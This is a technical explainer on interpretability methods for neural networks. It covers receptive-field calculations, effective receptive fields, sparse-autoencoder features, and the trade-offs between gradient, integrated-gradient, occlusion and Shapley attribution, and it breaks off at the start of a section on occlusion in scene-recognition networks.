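# Finding the inputs that drive a neural-network unit: effective receptive fields and input attribution

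## Receptive fields, attribution and what it means to drive a unit

Input attribution scores the parts of an input by how much each contributed to a number that a neural network computed. Often that number is the network's final output, such as an image classifier's score for "dog". It can also be a value inside the network, in which case the scores indicate which pixels or words made one part of the network respond. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks have learned and how they compute it, use these scores to work out what that part detects.

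### Units, convolutions and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A unit is any single number in the network whose value someone wants to explain, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of earlier numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. People say a unit "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a given unit will detect, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

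Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, restrict each unit to a small window of the layer below. A convolution slides one small set of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel. The stride is the step between positions, so a stride of 2 skips every other position and halves the width of the grid.

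Transformers work on tokens. In a language model, each token starts as a piece of text. In a vision transformer, each starts as a square patch of the image, usually with an extra class token that has no patch. Every layer holds one vector per token. In self-attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the matches into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one over *j*. Token *i* then receives the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ of the value vectors. In most language models, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The weights depend on the input and can be large at any distance, so a single layer can carry information from one corner of an image to the opposite one.

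*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) treats a convolution as a special form of attention. On that view, the vector at one position of a convolutional layer is the same kind of object as the vector of one token, and the same questions apply to both.

### The theoretical receptive field

The term receptive field comes from visual neuroscience, where it means the region of the visual field in which light changes a nerve cell's firing. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) defined a unit's receptive field in a convolutional network as the set of input pixels connected to the unit by some path through the network. This set depends only on the network's wiring and is the crudest answer to which inputs matter to the unit. Researchers now call it the theoretical receptive field, to distinguish it from measured ones.

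Its size follows from the kernels and strides. Suppose a unit depends on a stretch of *r* neighbouring positions in some layer, and that layer has kernel width *k* and stride *s*. The windows behind those *r* positions start *s* apart, so in the layer below they span *s*(*r* − 1) + *k* positions. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved this recursion from the top layer down to the pixels. For layers 1 to *L*, the width in pixels is

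$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Three layers of width 3 and stride 1 give a field 7 pixels wide. Strides greater than 1 make the field grow faster in later layers. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) calculates the field for the first four layers of Impala, a convolutional network from reinforcement learning. All four have kernels of width 3, and the second, a pooling layer, has stride 2. The field is 3 pixels wide after the first layer, then 5, 9 and 13 after the next three.

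In deep networks, the calculated receptive field becomes so large that it is nearly useless. In the network that Long and colleagues studied, which took images 227 pixels wide, the field grew from 11 pixels wide at the first convolutional layer to 163 at the fifth. If a network has several branches and they are aligned, its receptive field is that of the branch with the largest one. Araujo and colleagues used their *receptive field* library to compute a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier whose input images are usually only 224 pixels wide. A vision transformer doesn't need the calculation, because one self-attention layer already connects every patch to every token.

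Pixels outside a unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect the unit, but those inside it may have a large influence or practically none. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that influence, averaged over inputs, is concentrated in a fraction of the theoretical field. This average doesn't show which pixels made the unit fire on a particular image. To show that, a map can give every pixel or patch of the image an attribution score for the unit. Kim and colleagues call such a map an instance-specific effective receptive field.

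### Why researchers study sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron is often a poor choice of unit to score inputs for, because it can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. An attribution map for the Inception neuron might correctly highlight a cat's face in one image and a radiator grille in the next, but a reader would still not know what the neuron represents.

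One proposed explanation is superposition. A network may represent more properties of its inputs than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few of the properties are present at once. If networks do this, the directions are the right thing to study, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them.

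An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of one layer after the main network is finished. Let *h* be the vector of activations at one token. The encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b)\big),$$

where *b* is a learned offset and the matrix *W* has one row for each feature. Entry $z_k$ is large when *h*, after subtraction of the offset, points strongly in the direction of row *k*. If it points away, the ReLU sets $z_k$ to zero. (Bricken and colleagues add a second offset inside the ReLU, which acts as a threshold for each feature.) A decoder then tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, write the training loss as

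$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

with $\hat h$ for the rebuilt vector. The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction, and the penalty on the size of *z* pushes most entries to zero. There are many more features than neurons, but only a few are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 features, and analysed one dictionary of 4,096 in detail.

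The typical feature in that dictionary was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reached a similar result with an automated measure of interpretability. Neither finding shows that every feature is a natural part of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, warns that without suitable constraints features may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that a feature can have a meaning people recognise without being faithful to the model's computation, and that early enthusiasts tended to conflate these two properties.

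Attribution is well defined even for a feature that plays no part in the model's behavior. The encoder is a fixed formula on top of the network, so $z_k$ is a definite function of the input, and the question of which patches raised it has an answer. But with a bad feature, someone can learn exactly what drives $z_k$ and still learn very little about the model.

### Where a unit fires, what made it fire, and what it does next

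When a vision transformer processes a photograph of a dog on a beach, an SAE feature for dogs might activate most strongly at a token that began as a patch of sky. An activation map, which marks the positions where a unit fires, would then highlight the sky. But the feature could still be responding to the dog's face, if attention had carried information from the face to the sky token in an earlier layer. We could know both where the feature fires and which part of the image drives it without knowing whether it raises the network's score for "dog".

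The position where a unit fires is easy to confuse with the location of the evidence that drives it, because the two coincide in early convolutional layers. The theoretical receptive field there is a small window centred on the unit, so a unit that fires over a dog's ear can only be responding to something near the ear. Researchers carried the habit of equating the two over to transformers, where they need not coincide. Han and colleagues argue that the patch where a feature fires often only accompanies the evidence that drives it, because self-attention has already mixed information from the whole image.

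A separate line of research studies what a unit does to the output, usually by changing the unit and observing the model's behavior. *Towards Monosemanticity* distinguishes the conditions under which a feature is active from the feature's effects on later layers, and the SAE's training uses no information about those effects. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Input attribution works backward from the unit to the pixels or words, and deals only with what made the unit fire.

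### Five ways to score an input

Let $z(x)$ be the activation of a unit on the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where each $x_i$ might be a pixel. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of whatever is in $x$. For images, this is often plain black. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defends the use of a baseline by comparing it to how people ordinarily assign blame. We hold something responsible for an outcome by comparing that outcome with what would have happened without it.

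The gradient, $\partial z/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the activation changes when $x_i$ changes by a tiny amount. It needs no baseline, and one backward pass computes it for every pixel.

Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial z/\partial x_i$, multiplies that rate by the input's actual value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of the change in output if the input were set to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how it differs from the gradient using a model of future capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are investments of \$100,000 and \$1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. The first investment still accounts for \$105,000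 of the final capital, and the second for only \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, but the ranking by gradient times input is the one that explains what produced the present value.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the gradient at one point with an average along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

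With a black baseline, the image fades in from darkness as α goes from 0 to 1, and the method adds up each pixel's contribution to the climb in activation. The contributions must add up to the whole climb, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = z(x) - z(x').$$

This property is called completeness. In practice a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Occlusion uses no gradients. It replaces one part of the input with the baseline, runs the network again and records the drop in the unit's value, $z(x) - z(x_{[x_i = x'_i]})$. The score is easy to interpret because it is a measured change in the unit. The method is slow, since it needs one run per part, and the scores depend on the size of the part. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, the scores concentrated on the main subject only for the larger squares.

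Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. To compute them, one starts from the baseline and switches the parts of the input to their real values one at a time, recording how much the activation changes at each switch. A part's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of switching. The values satisfy completeness, but an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 parts and 10,000! orders, so anyone who uses the method has to sample from the orders.

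These methods can disagree even on trivial functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the entire line from the baseline to the input. Shapley gives ½ to each. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Yet setting $x_2$ to zero would drop the function from 1 to 0, so integrated gradients can give a score of zero to an input that the output depends on.

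The axioms used to justify integrated gradients do not remove this difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that integrate along a path satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem in which customers' demands can only raise the cost, whereas a pixel can lower an activation. They repaired the claim with an additional axiom. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then gave sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. But the axioms concern how to divide a total consistently. They do not require a part's score to match what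 the unit does when that part is removed, as the example with the minimum demonstrates.

### An AND unit and an OR unit

Two toy units illustrate the differences. Each has two inputs, such as "an eye is visible" and "a nose is visible", which are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The first unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, behaves like a logical AND, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The second, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, behaves like an OR, so one input is enough to bring it to 1 and the other adds nothing. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so both units go from 0 to 1.

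| | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Activation with only one input present | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion and the gradient both assign zero attribution to the OR unit's inputs at (1, 1), although the unit is fully on and only those inputs could have turned it on. The inputs sum to 2, well past the level at which the unit saturates, so neither a small change to an input nor the removal of one input changes the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this kind to argue against both gradients and one-at-a-time removal. Real images contain plenty of similar redundancy. For example, a unit that detects dogs may stay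 on when someone covers either ear alone.

Integrated gradients avoids that failure because its line passes through the region where the OR unit is still rising. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the OR unit rises over the first half of the line and then stays flat, while the AND unit stays flat and then rises. For both units, each input has a slope of 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half, so its attribution is ½. The order of the slopes distinguishes the two units, but the integral discards that order.

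No other path that treats the inputs equally fixes this. In both units the two inputs are interchangeable and the activation rises by 1. Any method that divides the whole rise among the inputs and gives interchangeable inputs the same share must assign (½, ½) in both cases, which is why the Shapley values agree. Ancona and colleagues proved a more general result about when a method's scores, added up over any group of inputs, equal the drop in output from removing that group. For the methods they studied, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. In the AND unit, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so no pair of scores can match all three drops, because one number per input can't record how the inputs combine.

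The same effect appeared in a trained network. Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels in the input to a handwritten-digit classifier, in the order that each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation is that many pixels have little effect individually but a considerable effect together. By contrast, all the methods gave the same scores on a very shallow network that classified film reviews. Each word contributed almost independently of the others in that network, so the distinction between AND and OR did not affect the scores.

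### Sufficient, necessary and causal

A part of an input is sufficient for a unit if it alone switches the unit on, and necessary if the unit goes off without it. Each input is necessary but not sufficient for the AND unit, and sufficient but not necessary for the OR unit. Occlusion tests necessity, and the last row of the table tests sufficiency by adding one input to an otherwise blank baseline. Together the two tests distinguish the units, which integrated gradients cannot do, however precisely they are computed.

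Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw the same distinction for parts inside a language model. Activation patching means saving some of the model's internal activations from a run on one text and copying them into a run on another. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore a behavior, while copying in the other direction shows which are necessary to maintain it. Their toy example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and needs both words. Restoring either word alone has no effect, so a careless researcher would conclude that neither matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with automatic searches that restore components one by one and discard any that seem to have no effect. Such a search finds at most one of an AND gate's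 two inputs, and which one it finds depends on the search order.

Real models contain OR gates too. When researchers disable certain attention heads in a language model, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A removal test would then measure only the remaining 30 percent and greatly understate the disabled head's normal importance.

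All these tests rely on what philosophers call the interventionist idea of cause, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, while everything else stays the same, would change the second. This distinguishes a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the effect. Photographs of boats usually contain water, so a unit that detects boats will tend to be active when water is in the picture. To find out whether the water drives the unit, someone has to change the water and leave the boat alone.

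On this account both inputs of the OR unit are causes, despite their occlusion scores of zero, because changing either input turns the unit on and off when the other is held at 0. The same change does nothing when the other input is held at 1. The claim "the nose drove this unit" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what replaced the nose and what else was in the picture. An attribution map leaves out most of this information. Gradients describe very small interventions near the actual image, and integrated gradients adds up many small ones along a line of partly faded, unnatural images. Neither method removes the nose and measures the result, which is the intervention most readers have in mind. A map of such scores is better treated as a prediction of what would happen, which can be checked by inserting or deleting the highest-ranked parts and recording the activation.

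Sundararajan and colleagues object to these checks because an image with altered pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, so the output could drop because the image is strange and not because evidence is missing. This was one of their reasons for relying on axioms. The objection is fair for any single test, but integrated gradients has the same problem, since it also depends on a baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, a blackbird's black feathers receive no credit for its recognition. Later researchers have tried white, blurred and noisy baselines, and averages over ordinary training images. An ordinary photograph is a less strange replacement than a black square, but it contains other objects that the unit may respond to.

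## The effective receptive field of a convolutional unit

A unit's theoretical receptive field contains every input pixel that could affect the unit. At NIPS 2016, Luo and colleagues introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), the region containing every input pixel with a non-negligible impact on the unit. They measured impact by the gradient $\partial y/\partial x_{i,j}$, where $y$ is the unit's activation and $x_{i,j}$ is one pixel. They introduced the ERF because a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car or pavement needs units that are affected by a large area, and the theoretical field can badly overstate how large that area is.

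### Measuring the field

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, usually starts from a measure of the network's error and works back from the output to the input, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. Luo and colleagues instead started from the central unit of a layer. They ran the network on an input, set the gradient to 1 at that unit and to 0 at every other unit in the layer, and propagated these values back to the pixels. The result at each pixel is the derivative of the central unit's activation with respect to that pixel. They repeated this for many inputs and averaged the resulting maps of derivatives.

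The central unit can represent the rest of its channel because a convolution applies the same kernel everywhere. Other units have roughly the same average field, shifted to their own positions, except near the borders of the image. Averaging over inputs matters only in a nonlinear network. In a linear network, the derivatives depend only on the weights, so every input gives the same map.

### Why the field is roughly Gaussian

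In a stack of *n* convolutional layers with stride 1, one channel each, no nonlinearity, and kernel weights all equal to 1, the gradient of a unit's output with respect to an input pixel is the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. A *k* × *k* kernel of ones is the product of a column and a row of ones, so we can count paths in each dimension separately and multiply the two counts.

With *k* = 2, each position hands its gradient to two positions in the layer below. Starting from a single 1, three layers give

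$$1,1 \qquad\qquad 1,2,1 \qquad\qquad 1,3,3,1 .$$

These are rows of Pascal's triangle. With *k* = 2, the gradient at pixel *t* after *n* layers is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, and for large *n* these coefficients follow a Gaussian curve. For any *k*, the gradient at pixel *t* is the coefficient of $z^t$ in $(1 + z + \dots + z^{k-1})^n$. With *k* = 3, three layers give 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. After 15 layers of the same width, there are 1,787,607 paths to the unit from the middle pixel and only one from each end pixel.

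Luo and colleagues extended the argument to kernels with unequal positive weights $w(0), \dots, w(k-1)$, scaled so that they sum to 1. Each path now counts in proportion to the product of the weights along it. That product is also the probability of the path in a random walk that moves *m* positions at each layer with probability $w(m)$. The gradient at pixel *t* is therefore the probability that the walk ends at *t*:

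$$o(t) = P(S_n = t), \qquad S_n = X_1 + \dots + X_n, \qquad P(X_i = m) = w(m).$$

$S_n$ is a sum of *n* independent steps, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is roughly Gaussian when *n* is large. Variances of independent steps add up. If the weights are equal, one step has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the standard deviation of the field is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}} .$$

Luo and colleagues treat σ as roughly the radius of the ERF. A more generous convention takes two standard deviations on each side, which covers about 95 percent of the total weight along one dimension. The theoretical width is $n(k-1)+1$. For kernels of width 3, the numbers are:

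| Layers | σ | Effective width (4σ) | Theoretical width | Effective as share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 31 | 41% |
| 60 | 6.3 | 25.3 | 121 | 21% |

Quadrupling the depth doubles the effective width and roughly quadruples the theoretical one, so the ratio of effective to theoretical width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The difference is greater in two dimensions, where a disc 25.3 pixels across covers only about 3 percent of a square 121 pixels wide. Widening the kernels enlarges the effective field much faster than adding layers, because σ grows almost in proportion to *k* but only with the square root of *n*. For example, six layers with kernels of width 9 have the same σ as sixty layers with kernels of width 3.

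The Gaussian is centred on the unit, so the pixels directly beneath it have the most influence on average. This gives some support to the common practice of using the place where a unit fires as a first guess at which part of the input drives it. Luo and colleagues concluded that a lot of local information remains even after many convolutional layers. The guess still gets less precise with depth, because σ keeps growing.

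### What the derivation assumes

Real kernels don't meet two conditions of the random walk. Every layer must have the same weights, because the walk takes the same kind of step at each layer, and none of the weights can be negative, because they serve as probabilities.

For networks with random weights, as at the start of training, Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by studying the variance of the gradient. They assumed that each weight has mean zero and variance *C*. The expected gradient is then zero at every pixel because positive and negative paths cancel, but their variances add. Going down one layer convolves the map of variances with a kernel of ones and multiplies it by *C*, so the counting argument applies unchanged to the variances. The theorem therefore describes the variance of the gradient. The gradient's typical magnitude is the square root of that variance, and the square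 root of a Gaussian curve is a Gaussian $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide.

The variance argument assumes that the gradients from above are independent of the current layer's weights, which is true in a linear network but generally false in a nonlinear one. To include ReLU units, whose derivative is 1 when they are on and 0 when they are off, Luo and colleagues also assumed that activations are distributed symmetrically around zero, so half the units are on, and that which units are on is independent of both the weights and the gradients from above. ReLU then multiplies every variance by the same constant, which doesn't change the shape of the field. (The paper gives this constant as 1/4, but it should be 1/2 for a derivative that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.) The independence assumption is the hardest to accept for a trained network, where the weights largely determine which units an image turns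 on.

Even when all the conditions hold, the central limit theorem only guarantees that the cumulative distribution approaches that of a Gaussian, so the gradient at an individual pixel can still differ from the Gaussian curve.

*How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the equal-weight model is realistic. They trained simple convolutional networks to judge whether two lit pixels on an empty background were closer together than a set distance, and the kernels in the early layers became nearly uniform. A single lit pixel then diffuses through these layers, and the width of the spread grows with the square root of the depth. Luo and colleagues derived the same law by following a gradient backwards instead of a pixel forwards. When the stride equals the kernel width *F*, the field grows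 exponentially, as $F^k$ after *k* layers.

Tomasini and colleagues found a similar change in the kernels of VGG11, an ordinary image classifier built as a plain stack of convolutions. When they trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, the kernels in layers 2 to 6 became smoother, while those in layers 1, 7 and 8 did not. In the version trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, every layer except the first had smooth kernels. But a smooth kernel need not be uniform or positive, so these results support the model only loosely.

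### Tests on random networks

Luo and colleagues checked the theory on artificial networks with 3 × 3 kernels and random inputs. Without nonlinearities, both uniform and random weights gave fields that looked perfectly Gaussian. With ReLU the fit was a little worse, partly because the central unit is often off, which makes the gradient zero at every pixel. When they averaged the fields of 20-layer networks over 100 runs, each with new weights and inputs, the result looked much more Gaussian.

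They measured size by counting the pixels whose value exceeded 4.55 percent of the value at the centre and taking the square root of the count. They describe this as a cut-off at two standard deviations, since 95.45 percent of a normal distribution lies within that range. But a Gaussian curve falls to 4.55 percent of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations, so their widths are somewhat larger than 4σ, though this doesn't affect the rate of growth.

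If the effective width grows with the square root of depth, plotting it against depth on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope 0.5. The measured slope was 0.56, so doubling the depth multiplied the width by 1.47 instead of the predicted 1.41. The ratio of effective to theoretical width had a slope of −0.43, against a predicted −0.5. The ratio adds little independent evidence, because the theoretical width is nearly proportional to depth, so the two slopes must differ by about 1.

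They also tested common design changes in a network of 15 ordinary layers. Replacing three layers with stride-2 convolutions enlarged the field significantly, because a stride of 2 doubles the length, in pixels, of every step the random walk takes in later layers. Replacing three with dilated convolutions, with factors of 2, 4 and 8, had a similar effect. Dilation spreads the kernel's weights apart, so a kernel of width 3 with a dilation factor of 4 reads positions −4, 0 and 4. A layer with factor *d* adds a variance of $2d^2/3$ to the walk, compared with 2/3 for an ordinary layer. The variance of the dilated network totals 64, so σ is 8 and the effective width is 32 pixels, about two and a half times the original 12.6.

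The random walk also explains why the dilated network's field was rectangular. Three long steps account for most of the variance, and that is too few steps for the central limit theorem to produce a bell shape.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, leaves the Gaussian shape unchanged. Skip connections make the field smaller. A residual network (ResNet) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the gradient can bypass the block without spreading sideways. If the two routes carry equal weight, a typical path goes through only half the blocks, and σ falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

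### Fields in trained networks

Luo and colleagues next measured the fields of two ResNets before and after training. The first had 17 residual blocks and no subsampling, and it reached 89 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The theoretical field of its top convolutional layer was 74 × 74 pixels, more than twice the width of the images. The effective field started much smaller and grew significantly during training, but it still didn't fill the 32 × 32 image by the end.

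The other network labelled the pixels of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. It had 16 residual blocks and halved its resolution four times, which gave the top layer a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. Training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to almost 150. If the effective field is treated as a disc, it grew from 3 to 7 percent of the theoretical area. Training can also create differences between layers. In the vision transformer studied in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), the gradient maps looked alike at every layer before training, but afterwards field size increased from layer to layer.

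So weights matter as well as wiring, and the square-root law may not carry over to trained networks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured the last convolutional layer of several ResNets trained on ImageNet and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to each field. Some of their results, with σ measured horizontally:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Theoretical width (pixels) | Fitted σ (pixels) |
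|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 899 | 96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 427 | 65 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 971 | 60 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 1451 | 61 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 971 | 78 |

(The number in each name is the depth in layers. The figure of 427 for ResNet-50 differs from the 483 that Araujo and colleagues calculated because the two software versions place their strides differently.)

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the depth triples and the theoretical width of the receptive field more than triples, but the effective field doesn't grow. Skip connections may be the reason, since they let much of the gradient bypass the added layers. A larger effective field doesn't mean higher accuracy either, since ResNet-34 has the largest field in the table and the lowest accuracy.

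The fitted widths are also very large compared with the images. For ResNet-50, two standard deviations on each side come to 259 pixels, while the images are 224 pixels wide. The averaged field at this depth covers almost the whole image, so a unit's position in the final 7 × 7 grid is weak evidence about which part of the image drove it.

The same maps contained a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels. Kim, Choi and colleagues traced it to kernels of odd width with a stride of 2. With width 3, for example, successive windows overlap by one pixel, so pixels alternate between belonging to two windows and belonging to one. Several such layers compound the imbalance. When the researchers padded the kernels to an even width and trained the networks further, the checkerboard disappeared. The pattern came from the design of the network rather than the content of any image, and averaging over many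 images is good at revealing such effects.

### Comparing architectures

Researchers now use ERFs mostly to compare network designs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, compared their new image network with a ResNet-50, the vision transformer DeiT-S and two other designs, using the following recipe:

1. Give the trained network an image at a resolution of 512 × 512 and take the central 2 × 2 positions in the output of its second processing block.
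2. Add up all the positive activations at those positions to get a single number.
3. Backpropagate from that number to the pixels and keep only the positive gradients.
4. Sum the gradients over the red, green and blue channels.
5. Average the resulting maps over all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

ResNet-50 had a localized field, and DeiT-S had one concentrated around the centre, even though its attention layers connect every patch to every other. The new network's field was broad with a clear peak in the middle, which Peng and colleagues interpret as stronger "global perception". The maps show that influence spreads further in the new network by the second block. But the comparison is visual and goes no deeper, and a convolutional network's field is bound to be local at that point because it has had few layers in which to spread. The new network also classifies images more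 accurately than DeiT-S, at 82.3 against 79.8 percent, but the ResNet results above are a reason not to assume that the broader field explains the difference.

An ERF is more convincing as a check on whether information can flow at all. Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that read image patches in sequence from top to bottom, so that early patches cannot receive information from later ones. In *SF-Mamba*, they report that the ERF of MambaVision, an existing network of this type, was largely missing its lower half at an intermediate layer because the architecture blocked information from those patches. After they added two tokens that carry information back to the start of the sequence, the ERF extended about equally in both directions.

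Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, used measured field sizes to choose a pooling factor. Their object detector combines features from neighbouring stages of a ResNet-50, and they wanted the combined features to cover regions of similar size. Averaged over 5,000 photographs, σ grew by a mean factor of 2.29 per stage, close to the stride of 2 between stages, so they pooled the earlier stage's features by a factor of 2. In one setting this gave a detection score of 38.4, against 38.2 without the extra pooling and 38.1 with a factor of 4. This ordering agrees with their reasoning, although the differences are small.

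These papers do not all measure the same quantity. Peng and colleagues keep only positive gradients, Lee and colleagues take absolute values, and Yoshimura and colleagues square the gradients. Squaring alone makes a field look smaller. If gradient size falls off as a Gaussian with standard deviation *s*, its square falls off with standard deviation $s/\sqrt{2}$, about 29 percent less. Sizes are therefore comparable only between fields computed the same way. In its comparison with a ResNet-18, *Edge-Aware and Content-Adaptive Infrared Gas Leak Detection for Industrial Safety Monitoring* (2025) treats the ERF as a measure of the features' sensitivity, and only as supporting evidence.

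### What an average leaves out

Suppose a unit responds to a dog's eye anywhere within a window 100 pixels wide. Its gradient might be concentrated on a patch 10 pixels wide, in a different place in each photograph. The average over thousands of photographs would be a smooth blob 100 pixels wide, which doesn't show which patch mattered in any one of them. Kim, Choi and colleagues note that the map from a single image is sparse and depends on the image, and they average to remove that variation, but an instance-specific ERF has to keep it.

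Recipes that combine all the channels at a position don't isolate a unit either, because a detector of dog faces and a detector of grass at the same position contribute to the same map. One could backpropagate from a single channel instead, but for a selective unit most of the maps would be blank, because a ReLU that is off has zero gradient everywhere. If a sparse-autoencoder feature is active on one image in a thousand, the other 999 contribute blank maps to an average over the validation set.

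The sign of the influence is also hard to preserve. For a unit that detects a bright spot on a dark background, brightening the spot raises the activation and brightening the surroundings lowers it. Keeping only positive gradients therefore omits the surroundings. Taking absolute values includes them but no longer distinguishes them from the spot. Averaging the signed gradients keeps the signs, but if a pixel's gradient is positive on some images and negative on others, the values cancel and the pixel appears to have no influence.

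Finally, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, and a large change can have a quite different effect, as it did for the OR unit in the previous section. Averaging gradients over 50,000 images does not help, because each gradient still describes only tiny changes. Measuring the effect of removing a whole region requires covering it and running the network again.

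## Covering parts of the image: units in a scene-recognition network

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured receptive fields by covering small squares of images, two years before Luo and colleagues introduced the gradient-based ERF. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what a convolutional network learns when it classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and bookstores, without labels for the objects in them. They compared Places-CNN, which had learned 205 scene categories from 2.4 million photographs, with ImageNet-CNN, which had the same design but had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million photographs.

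An experiment on the output of Places-CNN suggested that the network uses objects to recognize scenes. The researchers took photographs in which people had outlined every object and deleted one object at a time, always the one whose removal least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The objects that remained were roughly the minimum the network needed. The bed remained in 87 percent of bedrooms and the wall in only 28 percent. The experiment did not show whether any single unit inside the network responds to beds.

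### Measuring a field with an occluder

What Zhou and colleagues call a unit is a whole channel, and they located it in each image by the position where it fired most strongly. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Run 200,000 images, about half of scenes and half of objects, through the network and keep the *K* images on which the channel reaches its highest activations.
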